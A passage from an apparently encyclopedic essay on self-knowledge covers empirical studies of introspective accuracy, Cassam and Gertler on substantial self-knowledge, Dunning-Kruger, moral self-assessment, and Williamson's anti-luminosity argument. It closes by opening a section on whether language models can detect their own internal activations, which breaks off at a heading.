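Suppose the estimates are 1 for size, 0.9 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen. If Nora says her weights were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, their correlation with the estimates is 0.97. If she says 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, because she thinks of herself as someone who loves to cook, the correlation is 0.10. Correlation depends on the pattern of the weights, not their overall scale, so halving all her answers in the first case would still give 0.97. Researchers can detect this kind of difference by also measuring the average gap between the stated and estimated weights.

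Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this approach with nine features. Each participant made 100 choices between hypothetical homes or real films, and those who chose films later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers also tested whether people had simplified their choices, for example by considering only one feature. Only 40% of participants weighed all the features, though earlier research had assumed that everyone did.

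The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about *how* they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

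The researchers then recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that participant's weights. The observers were fairly accurate for homes, with an average correlation of about 0.63, but less so for films, where it was only about 0.32. The participants themselves were more accurate in both cases, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. This is the clearest conflict with Nisbett and Wilson, who could explain why people are accurate about obvious influences but expected observers to be just as accurate.

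This result doesn't prove that people introspect. Nora might infer her weights from something that observers don't know, such as how much she hated her last flat, just as someone can learn that a song is going through her head by noticing that she is humming rather than by hearing it in her mind. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Cassam could accept the result, because he thinks people's own feelings are part of their evidence. If Nora felt a pang of regret whenever she gave up a quiet flat, she had better evidence than the observer even if she was inferring too.

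Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44, much lower than the study found. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found far less self-knowledge. His 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features, and ranked those features by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the feature that seemed to matter most in their choices, while random guessing would give about 11%. People may know less about why they choose food than about why they choose homes. But 27 choices are not many for estimating how much each of nine features mattered, and Morris's team found in simulations that they needed a large number of choices to estimate this accurately. Some of Farber's participants may have known which feature mattered most to them, and been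 counted as wrong only because the estimates were inaccurate.

### When to trust an explanation

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their judgements correctly when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and few other causes seem plausible. For example, if a stranger has just punched a man, the man knows why he dislikes the stranger. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers also have some idea of how they weigh different kinds of information, perhaps because they were taught how to do it.

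The participants in Morris's studies had similar advantages. The researchers set out the features that might matter in tables, told people beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, and questioned them soon after they had made 100 similar choices. Few real decisions are like this. The studies also didn't test whether people notice influences such as position, and the researchers excluded anyone who had chosen the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. So a shopper could know exactly how much she cares about sheerness and price and still not know that she favours whatever is on the right.

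People should be more cautious about explanations when something that seems irrelevant may have influenced them, such as the order in which they saw the options or what they had just seen. They also tend to overlook small causes of large effects. Insomniacs whom Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or neurosis and overlooked things like a hot bedroom or smoking before bed. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but the participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers put the question.

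People's confidence that they know their own reasons is a poor guide to whether they do. Among people who had missed every switched photograph, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them. In the studies of homes and films, some people described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance, but people's ratings of their own insight didn't predict who would be accurate. Everyday experience seldom corrects such mistakes either. An insomniac who blames stress may sleep soundly through a very stressful week, but he can put that down to exhaustion and go on blaming stress.

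An explanation of many choices is also easier to check than an explanation of one. If Nora says that she cares more about quiet than about kitchens, she can look back at the flats she has turned down and see whether they fit. But even if she is right, she may have taken this particular flat because it was the last one she saw that day, not because it was quiet.

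## Knowledge of one's character, values and abilities

Nora has turned down one noisy flat after another, so she can reasonably conclude that she cares about quiet. It takes more to conclude that she is fussy, or that she puts her own comfort before her family's. Cassam counts all such self-knowledge as substantial rather than trivial. He doesn't define the contrast, but lists ten marks of the substantial kind:

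1. Fallibility: the person could be wrong.
2. Obstacles: repression, self-deception, bias or embarrassment can get in the way.
3. Self-conception: the truth may clash with the person's picture of herself.
4. Challenge: other people can question her claim.
5. Corrigibility: other people can correct it.
6. Non-transparency: she can't generally find the answer by asking which attitude she ought to have.
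7. Evidence: she needs evidence to know it.
8. Effort: finding out takes mental work.
9. Indirectness: she doesn't know it immediately.
10. Value: knowing it matters practically or morally.

None of the ten marks of substantial self-knowledge is necessary, and together they don't define it. Self-knowledge is more substantial the more of them it has. Lynch's *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* points out that the kind of state known doesn't determine whether the knowledge is substantial. Wanting vanilla and wanting another child are both desires, but usually only knowledge of the second is substantial.

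Cassam's draft chapter *Knowing Yourself* describes Woody, now a grown man who fights with his teenagers about their bedrooms. When he pictures the bedrooms, or remembers leaving his desk untidy, he feels dismay and irritation. He infers from this that he cares about tidiness. He then has to ask whether he cares enough to count as fastidious, or so much that he has obsessive compulsive disorder. Like Katherine, he can go by feelings that other people can't observe.

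The philosopher Gilbert Harman would say that Woody has no character traits to find out about, because character traits as people ordinarily conceive them don't exist. Harman relies on experiments such as Stanley Milgram's, in which 65% of participants were willing to give a stranger what they thought was a 450-volt shock. He thinks the situation explains such behaviour better than character does. Cassam replies that character can explain some of what people do without explaining everything. Woody tidies at home, at work and at bedtime, and no single situation explains that.

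### Gertler's dilemma

Cassam says there is "no excuse" for philosophers who try to explain only trivial self-knowledge, partly because they may wrongly assume that other self-knowledge is like it. Gertler replies that all but the last of Cassam's ten marks of substantial self-knowledge concern how people know things about themselves or how they can go wrong. But Cassam also argues that nearly all self-knowledge is fallible, open to correction and inferred from evidence. Gertler argues that if he is right, most of the marks apply to trivial self-knowledge too, and philosophers who generalise from it won't go far wrong, but if the two kinds do differ, philosophers curious about unusually easy or secure knowledge have good reason to study the trivial kind.

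The diner who ordered chocolate ice cream and found that he wanted vanilla shows how serious the problem is. He was wrong about what he wanted, and he corrected himself on the evidence he got when the dessert arrived. A friend who had often seen him leave his chocolate ice cream unfinished could have challenged him when he ordered. Cassam's own arguments imply that he probably couldn't have found out what he wanted by asking what he ought to want, and that he learned it indirectly. So six of the ten marks seem to fit his case, even though Cassam uses ice cream flavours as an example of trivial self-knowledge.

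Gertler suggests a variation in which the diner is blind to his preference for vanilla because he is emotionally invested in seeing himself as a devotee of chocolate. He now faces an obstacle to knowing his preference, and the discovery bears on his self-conception, so it seems more natural to call it substantial. These two features seem to account for most of the difference between the cases. Value doesn't separate them as neatly, since a patient in an emergency room may save her own life by knowing that she feels pain and not nausea.

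Cassam replies in the draft that the difference is one of degree. Woody consciously works out that he is fastidious, whereas a man who knows that he believes he is wearing socks isn't aware of inferring anything. This preserves the distinction but doesn't support the charge that philosophers have "no excuse", because Gertler can accept a difference of degree and still study the easy cases. The distinction is more useful for making predictions. If self-conception interferes with self-knowledge, people should judge themselves less accurately on traits they badly want to have or lack than on traits they don't mind about.

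### Ability, and what the correlations mean

Researchers can check people's opinions of their abilities against tests. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance. Squaring this gives 0.08, so differences in self-ratings account for about 8% of the differences in performance. Another way to read a correlation r is to pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating will also perform better. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

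1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.29 that is about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.8 would give about 80%.

Imperfect tests make people look less perceptive about themselves than they are. If a test and a self-rating each partly reflect chance, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between people's real ability and their settled opinion of it. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, an observed correlation of 0.29 would correspond to about 0.39. Zell and Krizan also found closer agreement when people rated a specific skill and when the task was objective, familiar or simple. Similarly, Schwitzgebel (2010) writes in *Self-Unconsciousness* that he knows he is good at Scrabble because it is a narrow skill and players keep score.

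A correlation doesn't show whether people rate themselves too highly, since it could be perfect even if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. Overrating is common. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2020) pooled data from more than 950,000 people and found that people strongly tend to rate themselves above average, more so for personality traits than for abilities.

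### Whether the incompetent are blind to their incompetence

The best-known claim about overrating one's own abilities comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who tested people on grammar, logic and humour in 1999. As Schwitzgebel summarises their results in *A Moral Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2017), people in the bottom quarter rated themselves a bit above average, while the best performers were more accurate and tended to underrate themselves slightly. Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people need the skill in order to notice their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know that an argument is fallacious will think he has reasoned well.

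The same pattern can appear even if the worst performers judge themselves as well as anyone else does. Suppose the correlation between people's true and self-rated percentiles is 0.3, and the self-ratings are as spread out as the true ones. On average, people will then place themselves only three tenths as far from the middle as they really are. Suppose also that everyone adds 15 points out of vanity.

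| Group | True average percentile | Average self-rating without vanity | Average self-rating with vanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 39 | 54 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 46 | 61 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 54 | 69 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 61 | 76 |

The bottom quarter now overrate themselves by about 41 points and the top quarter underrate themselves by about 11, though the same rule produced every number in the table. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are only weakly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

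The overestimates are still real. Someone at the 12th percentile who thinks she is at the 54th is badly mistaken, but the pattern alone can't show that her lack of skill caused the mistake. A better test is whether self-ratings are more scattered, or follow ability less closely, among people with less ability. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, looked for these patterns in the intelligence scores of 929 adults and found neither. Kruger and Dunning could still be right about particular skills, such as logic, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

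### Personality, and what friends know

Most personality traits have no test with right answers, so researchers often compare self-ratings with ratings by acquaintances. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, collected ratings from their friends and from strangers, and also observed how the participants behaved in a laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, and all three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness.

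Anxiety is partly hidden from other people, so each person has better evidence about their own. Intelligence shows in what people say and do, and most people would like to have more of it. These cases fit the prediction about self-conception fairly well. Schwitzgebel reports that in a 1993 study by Oliver John and Richard Robins, people whose peers saw some unflattering traits in them, including laziness and unfairness, were slightly *less* likely to see those traits in themselves. The peers may have been wrong, since a group of friends can share a false opinion of someone.

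According to Gertler, spouses and close friends are typically better than the person herself at predicting actions that come from deep-seated, unconscious tendencies. She thinks vanity is only part of the reason. Conscious thoughts and feelings may be poor evidence about such tendencies, and people often do better to ignore them and consider what they have done before, or even what people like them usually do. This raises a difficulty for Cassam's account of Woody, whose evidence comes mainly from his feelings. But Cassam also allows behavioural evidence, and fastidiousness may show up in feelings more clearly than most traits do.

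### Learning about oneself from facts about everyone

Carruthers thinks Cassam's view of substantial self-knowledge is too narrow, because Cassam's examples all concern what a person can learn from her own past behaviour, feelings and thoughts. Carruthers argues that much of the most important self-knowledge comes from what psychologists have discovered about people in general. He adds that the inscription "Know thyself" at Delphi was probably meant to remind worshippers that they were mortal, which is true of everyone.

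For example, the shopper who prefers the stockings on the right can't find out by introspection that their position influenced her, but she can read about the experiment and conclude that it may have. She learns only a probability this way, because some shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. To find out whether she is one of them, she would need evidence about herself, such as a record of her choices when someone rearranges the table. Carruthers's point is therefore better as an addition to Cassam's view than as a replacement for it.

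Carruthers's example is implicit bias, a tendency to react favorably or unfavorably to a social group, which may conflict with what a person sincerely says about that group. He asks whether people have a moral duty to get tested for it. The usual test is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can using two keys. Someone who is faster when "pleasant" shares a key with white faces than when it shares one with black faces is scored as preferring white people.

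People may be able to detect their own implicit attitudes without taking a test. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn, Judd and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their test scores for five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the scores agreed only weakly with the attitudes people stated openly. One study also suggested that participants knew something about their own reactions beyond how people in general would respond. In a larger follow-up with the same main title, Morris and Kurdi (2023) concluded that inferences from facts anyone could observe about the participants didn't explain all of the accuracy.

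People were good mainly at predicting the *pattern* of their own scores. Suppose Ralph, the egalitarian professor, correctly predicts that he will show more bias against one group than against another. He may still think that both biases are mild and typical, when they are far stronger than his colleagues'. Hahn's participants were much less accurate about how they compared with other people. The correlation between predictions and scores can therefore be high within each person but low between people. Researchers also dispute how well the test predicts behaviour, so Ralph could predict his scores perfectly and still not know how he treats his students.

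### Whether people know if they are good

Schwitzgebel thinks people's self-knowledge is worst when it comes to their moral character. On his view, a character trait is a pattern in how someone tends to act and react. People know such patterns in themselves fairly well when they are narrow, easy to observe and neither flattering nor shameful, but moral goodness is broad, hard to observe and flattering. He guesses that the correlation between people's moral character and their opinion of it is about zero.

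Schwitzgebel admits that there is little direct evidence on how well people know their own moral character, because both moral character and people's honest opinions of it are hard to measure. But he and Joshua Rust did check one small piece of conduct. They asked philosophy professors what share of students' emails they answered, and 66% said at least 98%. Schwitzgebel and Rust then sent the professors emails designed to look as if they came from undergraduates. Those who had claimed at least 98% answered 64% of them, and the others answered 57%. The correlation between claimed and measured responsiveness was 0.11, which means that if you compared two professors, the one who claimed to answer more emails would actually have answered more about 54% of the time.

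The gap between 98% and 64% is hard to explain away, but the low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Two thirds of the professors gave almost the same answer, which left little variation to correlate with the measured rates, and a few test emails measure a person's habits only roughly. A professor can also misjudge how much of her email she answers and still be right that she is kind. The study shows that professors overrate how well they meet a duty even when they could easily have checked, so it is plausible that they do the same with vaguer duties.

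Schwitzgebel also suspects that the worst people overrate themselves most, because it takes some moral ability to recognise a moral failing. Habitual liars, for example, may see nothing wrong with lying, or assume that everyone does it. He contrasts this with running, where a slow runner only has to notice that others finish first. The suggestion is reasonable, but if the correlation between character and self-opinion is near zero, good and bad people will rate themselves about equally on average, and the worst will overrate themselves most. Evidence of that pattern therefore wouldn't show that they were especially bad at recognising their own failings. Schwitzgebel sketches four possible relationships between character and self-opinion, and says that nobody knows which is closest to the truth.

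### Vices that hide themselves

In *Vice Epistemology*, Cassam defines intellectual character vices as traits that impede effective and responsible inquiry, such as gullibility, dogmatism and closed-mindedness. *Why our political leaders make terrible decisions*, a 2019 New Statesman review of a later book of his on the subject, describes him as expanding on Dunning and Kruger's idea. He calls some of these vices "stealthy" because having them makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to learn that one has them.

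Cassam's example is Oliver, who believes that government agents brought down the World Trade Center in 2001 with planted explosives. As Lynch points out, Oliver can easily find out *that* he believes this by reviewing what he takes to be the evidence. If someone asks him why he believes it, he will talk about that evidence. Cassam thinks a better explanation is that Oliver is gullible and biased towards conspiracy theories, and Oliver doesn't know this about himself.

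In LSE's *Intellectual Vice and Self-awareness*, the difficulty appears as a "paradox of self-knowledge". For closed-mindedness, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To discover by reflection that he is closed-minded, Oliver must seriously consider that he may have dismissed good evidence.
2. Considering this seriously takes open-mindedness.
3. If Oliver is closed-minded, he lacks open-mindedness.
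4. So if he is closed-minded, he won't discover it by reflection.

Complacency is similarly hard to notice in oneself, since a complacent person won't bother to look for it. Other faults, such as spite, don't stop a person from thinking clearly about himself, so a spiteful man may know perfectly well that he is spiteful. Intellectual virtues aren't hard to notice in this way either, since being open-minded makes it easier to ask whether one is. These points don't depend on Kruger and Dunning's figures, so they would hold even if that result turned out to be an artefact.

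The third step is too strong. People are closed-minded to different degrees and about different things. Oliver may be willing to hear that he is wrong about football, and he may see at once what is wrong with arguments that the moon landings were faked. If he has some open-mindedness, the argument shows only that he is unlikely to discover his vice by reflection. It also leaves open whether he could discover it in some other way.

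If a friend tells Oliver about his vice, he may decide that the friend has fallen for the official story. It might work better to have him judge the vice before he knows it is his. Suppose his sister shows him an argument about the moon landings that treats every missing document as proof of a cover-up and every witness as a liar. He says that nothing could change its author's mind. She then shows him his own messages about the towers, which follow the same pattern. He can still insist that his case is different, but he now has to explain how.

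Schwitzgebel assesses his own character by taking what he calls an "icy look" at simple facts. He thinks of himself as a good member of his department, but he does less committee work than average and forgets too many meetings with students. When drivers are queuing to leave a motorway, he counts how many wait and how many cut in at the last moment. If 48 wait and he is one of two who cut in, he is in the 96th percentile for jerks. He knows he could always pick a measure that makes him look good, so it would help to choose one before looking at the results.

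*Self-Knowledge by Looking at Others* (2019) suggests a less direct method, noticing how other people seem. On some mornings every song on the radio sounds trite to Schwitzgebel, and he has learned that this reflects his mood more than the songs. Likewise, a man who seems to be surrounded by fools and bores should suspect that he is a jerk. Oliver could take it as a warning if everyone who disagrees with him seems either stupid or dishonest. Schwitzgebel says he knows of no empirical evidence that this method works, and it has an obvious weakness, since Oliver believes those people really are stupid or dishonest.

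Fiction can have a similar effect. Cassam imagines someone who reads *Anna Karenina* and recognises his own coldness in Anna's husband, Karenin. Cassam argues that the reader must already know something about how he behaves to see the resemblance, so the novel isn't really the source of his self-knowledge. It makes his behaviour stand out and helps him find a word for it.

Sometimes people discover their overconfidence only through a shock, as when a patient dies of an illness that the doctor was sure she had correctly identified as something else. Even then, knowing about the vice may not cure it. Cassam cites evidence that people can accept that they have been less accurate than they thought and remain just as confident about their next judgement. He therefore recommends procedures that hospitals impose on every doctor. A rule that requires a second opinion can catch a mistaken diagnosis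 even if the doctor never learns that she is overconfident.

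## Whether there is any state one can always know one is in

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that nobody can always know what state they are in, because nobody can reliably tell apart feelings that are almost exactly alike. This limit would apply even to a careful person with nothing to hide, who might avoid the many mistakes about herself that vanity, badly framed questions and hidden influences cause. Williamson (1996) published an earlier version of the argument in a journal article.

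Williamson calls a condition "luminous" if, whenever it obtains, the person is in a position to know that it does. She is in a position to know something if nothing prevents her from knowing it, so she will know it once she has done what she can to settle the question. Luminosity is weaker than exhaustiveness. A man absorbed in a film may not know that his foot hurts, but he would know if he attended to it, so his pain could still be luminous. Luminosity doesn't imply infallibility either, since pain could be luminous even if people sometimes believed they were in pain when they weren't. To show that a state isn't luminous, Williamson needs a case in which someone is in that state, attends to it as carefully as she can, and still can't know that she is in it.

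### A slow morning

Williamson's example is feeling cold. Suppose Ines sits outside from six in the morning until noon. She is freezing at first and hot by the end, but she warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. All morning she considers whether she feels cold. At first she firmly answers yes. Later she starts to hedge, then says it's hard to tell, and by noon she firmly answers no.

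Six hours contain 21.6 million milliseconds, so we can number the moments from 0 to 21,600,000. Williamson's argument uses four claims:

1. Start: at moment 0, Ines feels cold.
2. End: at moment 21,600,000, she doesn't feel cold.
3. Luminosity: if she feels cold at any moment, she knows at that moment that she does.
4. Margin: if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.

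The third claim follows if feeling cold is luminous, because Ines is already doing all she can to settle the question. If C(i) means that she feels cold at moment i, and K(i) means that she knows it, the argument runs:

C(0) → K(0) → C(1) → K(1) → C(2) → … → C(21,600,000)

Luminosity lets us infer each K from the C before it, and the margin claim lets us infer the next C from that K. After repeating these two steps 21.6 million times, we conclude that Ines feels cold at noon, which contradicts the second claim.

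At least one of the four must therefore be false. The first two describe the morning, so we have to reject luminosity or the margin claim. Williamson keeps the margin claim because he thinks knowledge has to be reliable. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, illustrates this with a prankster who puts a screen outside someone's window and projects a film of rain onto it. It happens to be raining, so the person inside correctly believes that it is. But she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped.

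Now suppose that Ines feels cold at one moment but not a millisecond later. Her confidence that she feels cold, and its basis, hardly change in that time, so she is still almost as confident when the belief has become false. Williamson concludes that her earlier belief wasn't reliable enough to be knowledge. She can know that she feels cold only while she is some distance from the point at which the feeling stops, and this distance is her margin for error.

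If we give up luminosity, the other three claims are consistent. For example, Ines might stop knowing at 7:07 that she feels cold, but not stop feeling cold until 7:12. For those five minutes she would feel cold and be thinking about whether she did, without being able to know that she did.

### Whether this is only the puzzle about baldness

The argument looks like an old puzzle about vague words. A man with no hair is bald, and one extra hair can't stop a bald man from being bald. Repeating the second claim leads to the false conclusion that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald. The argument about Ines may go wrong in the same way.

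Williamson's test is to make the vague words precise. If we define "bald" as having fewer than 10,000 hairs, the claim about one extra hair is false of a man with 9,999. Suppose we similarly define exactly when Ines feels cold, using a measurement of her body that she can't see. The margin claim is as plausible as before, because it rests on her limited ability to tell her feelings apart, not on the vagueness of "cold". We can also make "knows" precise by not counting borderline cases as knowledge, which makes the margin claim easier to accept because it then applies to fewer moments.

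In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) puts the argument compactly. Luminosity and Williamson's reliability requirement together entail that whenever someone feels cold, she also feels cold in all very similar cases. Like the claim that one extra hair never stops a bald person from being bald, this can't be true of anything that changes gradually. The reliability requirement doesn't entail it without luminosity.

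### If feeling cold depends on judging that one does

A defender of luminosity can still reject the margin claim. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker argues that the fact that knowledge requires reliability doesn't establish it. A woman looking at a green leaf can know that it is green even if it could easily have turned brown by now, because she wouldn't then have believed it was green. The threat to knowledge is a false belief in a similar case. If Ines stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief about it. We could rule out this possibility by assuming that if she believes it at one moment, she believes it at the next, but then she would still believe it at noon. Weatherson similarly argues that Williamson uses the wrong rule about reliability, and that the right one might not conflict with luminosity.

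If Ines were judging the temperature of the air, such perfect timing would be a fluke, and Berker agrees that Williamson's argument works for cases like that. But constitutivists and many others think feelings are different. On their view, a person who has fully considered the matter can't believe she feels cold unless she does, so Ines's timing would be no accident. Berker objects that Williamson assumes these philosophers are wrong.

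But Berker doesn't show that they are right. To support some connection of this kind, he considers the philosopher Ernest Sosa's example of a man whose beliefs fit together well but are wildly at odds with his experience. For instance, the man believes that he has a splitting headache when his head doesn't hurt at all. Berker thinks nobody could be like this. He admits that whether someone who reflects carefully can be wrong about feeling cold is a different question, and he leaves it open.

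Srinivasan first defends Williamson on the assumption that there is no such connection. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot of marbles" is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Likewise, when Ines first stops feeling cold, she is still somewhat disposed to believe that she feels cold. Even if she drops the belief in time, she could easily have kept it, so she did not know a moment earlier that she felt cold.

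Berker had objected that applying a similar suggestion repeatedly would force us to accept that someone could feel extremely hot and believe that she feels cold. Srinivasan doesn't find this absurd. A person might, for example, hold a theory of the mind that makes her distrust all her inclinations to judge how she feels. She would be so unlike Ines that her mistake would have no bearing on what Ines knows.

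To answer constitutivists, Srinivasan relies on a stricter rule of Williamson's. Ines doesn't know that she feels cold, by this rule, if in a very similar case she doesn't feel cold but is almost as confident that she does, even if she isn't confident enough to *believe* it. She can therefore fail to meet the rule's standard for knowledge even if she never has a false belief about how she feels.

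Berker's counterexample uses imaginary units of felt cold called "freezons". Suppose Ines goes from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 100% to 0%. She feels cold when she is above 30 freezons, and believes it when she is more than 80% confident. If she warms at a steady rate, both the feeling and the belief end at 7:12. Just before then she is right that she feels cold, but by Williamson's rule she doesn't know it, because she is still 80% confident at 7:12, when she no longer feels cold. Berker calls this verdict "daft", since her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be. He compares her to a light that turns red when a room gets too warm. We would call a good light reliable even though no real light changes colour instantly.

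Srinivasan replies that having confidence that rises and falls with the facts does not make someone reliable. She imagines Henry, whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of the glass that is full. When the glass is a fifth full, he thinks there is a 20% chance that it is at least half full, though anyone can see that it isn't.

In the best example, Mirra is looking at two rows of what seem to be barns, but the second row is fake. She is 70% confident that the first row is real, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident that the second is, which is just too little. So she has no false belief about either row, but it would be odd to say she *knows* the first row is real.

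This supports the stricter rule for barns, which are real or fake whatever Mirra thinks. The rule less clearly applies to a feeling that partly depends on the person's own judgement. Srinivasan accepts that someone could refuse to apply it there, but says they would then have to exempt self-knowledge from requirements that other knowledge has to meet. Some constitutivists willingly do this because they deny that self-knowledge is a cognitive achievement. Anyone who thinks it is one, as Cassam does, has little reason to resist Williamson's argument.

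Some evidence also counts against a very tight connection between experiences and considered judgements about them. The philosophers at Santa Cruz still disagreed about the feel of thought after a week's discussion, so unless their experiences differed, some of them were wrong. Feeling cold is much simpler, however, and people may judge it more accurately.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson also replies that a sensation may be part of the thought about it. If Ines thinks "I'm having *this* sensation", even a slight change in the sensation gives her a different thought, so she couldn't easily have had the same thought falsely. This defends her knowledge that she feels like *this* better than her knowledge that she feels *cold*, because the second also requires her to know that this sensation is one of cold.

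### Knowing that one knows

Many philosophers have held that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. They call this the KK principle, and it means that knowledge is luminous. But people can gain and lose knowledge gradually, so Williamson's argument applies to knowledge too.

Suppose a man learned the date of a battle at school, and his memory of it fades over thirty years until he can only guess. He changes very little from one day to the next, so if he can know today that he knows the date, he will still know the date tomorrow. If the KK principle were true, he would be able to know tomorrow that he knew it, so he would still know it the day after, and so on for the rest of his life. But he eventually forgets. So there was a day when he knew the date but couldn't know that he knew it. On that day he might have given the right answer in a quiz and honestly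 said that he was guessing.

The same limit applies to knowing that one knows that one knows. Suppose Ines stops feeling cold at 7:12, and she can know something about her state only if it will still be true five minutes later. She can then know that she feels cold until 7:07, know that she knows it until 7:02, and so on, with each level ending five minutes earlier. Even at six in the morning, when she is freezing, she can have only 14 levels of knowledge, because a fifteenth would require her to still feel cold at 7:15.

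Berker's reply is less useful for defending the KK principle. It is fairly plausible that feeling cold depends on judging that one feels cold, but much less plausible that knowing the date of a battle depends on judging that one knows it. The paper *Anti-luminosity* rejects Williamson's argument about feeling cold but still offers a counterexample to the KK principle. In *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, De Rizzo (2025) also allows that Williamson's argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but denies that it carries over straightforwardly to belief.

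*Anti-luminosity* also argues that people don't always know *whether* they feel cold. Always knowing whether one feels cold is a stronger condition than luminosity, because it also requires knowing that one *doesn't* feel cold when one doesn't. For example, perhaps everyone who is awake can know that she is awake, but it doesn't follow that someone who is asleep can know that she isn't awake.

If Williamson is right that people can't always tell whether they are in pain, then one objection to treating knowledge as a state of mind fails. The objection is that people can always tell what state of mind they are in but can't always tell whether they know something.

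### How much ignorance the argument establishes

Williamson's argument applies to nearly any condition that a person can gradually enter or leave while considering whether she is in it. A pain can fade slowly, and so can the impression that there is a purple patch on the wall. Suppose a woman loses her faith over ten years and asks herself each morning whether she still believes in God. If the argument extends to belief, then on at least one of those mornings she will still believe in God but be unable to know that she does.

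There are a few exceptions, such as existing, since nobody can stop existing while still considering whether she exists. Nor can anyone consider whether she is thinking that it is raining without thinking it, so the thought can't fade while she is still considering the question. Burge used thoughts of this kind in his account of self-knowledge. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, adds that mental events and processes are among the best candidates for luminosity, and that Williamson could be right about states without having ruled out luminous events and processes.

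Measuring instruments might not help in cases near the boundary. Suppose scientists found something in the body that rises and falls with how cold people feel. To use it to tell whether Ines feels cold at 7:10, they would need to know which readings go with feeling cold. They could learn this from people who know that they feel cold, but those people would all be some way from the boundary. Schwitzgebel's wife can tell that he is angry about the dishes when he can't, but it is hard to see who could tell that Ines feels cold when she can't.

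Williamson's argument may establish only very slight ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Keith DeRose's point that the argument doesn't threaten knowledge in clear cases. When Ines is freezing, she would still feel cold in any nearly identical situation, so she can know that she feels cold. In Berker's version of the morning, she feels cold for 72 minutes, and the margin claim requires her to be ignorant of this only for the last millisecond. Her ignorance would probably last longer, since her feelings and confidence hardly change over a whole minute either. With a margin of five minutes, she would be ignorant for about 7% of the time she felt cold. If she had instead stepped out of a snowstorm into a hot bath, the doubtful stage would have passed almost at once.

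Some philosophers therefore think that most of what they wanted survives the argument. Williamson says that we are "cognitively homeless", meaning that something is hidden from us in every interesting part of our lives. Fumerton (2009), in *Luminous enough for a cognitive home*, replies that people's inner lives still differ importantly from everything else they know about. Reed (2006), in *Shelter for the cognitively homeless*, proposes a weaker kind of luminosity that he thinks the argument doesn't touch. Monaghan (2008), in *Williamson and the Argument from Luminosity*, considers the argument unsound, but says that mental states are at least partially luminous even if they aren't totally so.

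The argument also doesn't refute the view that anyone who feels cold has *justification* for believing it. As Berker points out, a justified belief can be false. A man can be justified in believing that his book is on his desk at home even if a burglar has just taken it. So right up to 7:12, and for a short while afterwards, Ines could be justified in believing that she feels cold.

If Williamson is right, self-ignorance is possible for almost any state that comes and goes gradually, even in someone attentive, honest and rational. This supports the weakest reading of the claim that self-ignorance is normal, but is not evidence that such ignorance is common. It also doesn't explain the failures that matter most to people. Ines loses track of her feeling only when she barely has it, whereas Oliver, the conspiracy theorist, may be extremely closed-minded without knowing it.

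## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

When Schwitzgebel looks for anger about the dishes and finds none, a psychologist can measure his heart rate but can't observe what he feels directly. Researchers can check what a language model says about itself more directly, because they can record every number it computes while answering a question and change some of those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

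A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It turns each token in the text so far into a long list of numbers. A series of layers, often several dozen, updates these lists, and the model uses the result to choose the next token. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers usually use "internal states" to mean patterns in these activations, and the phrase doesn't imply that the model thinks or feels anything.

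A model can describe its inner life fluently without any access to its activations. Its training text is full of people describing their moods, doubts and second thoughts, and it can imitate these descriptions. The split-brain patient P.S. explained just as fluently why he had pointed to a shovel, though he had no access to the real cause. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone therefore can't distinguish a model's introspection from confabulation.

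### Standards for a machine's self-report

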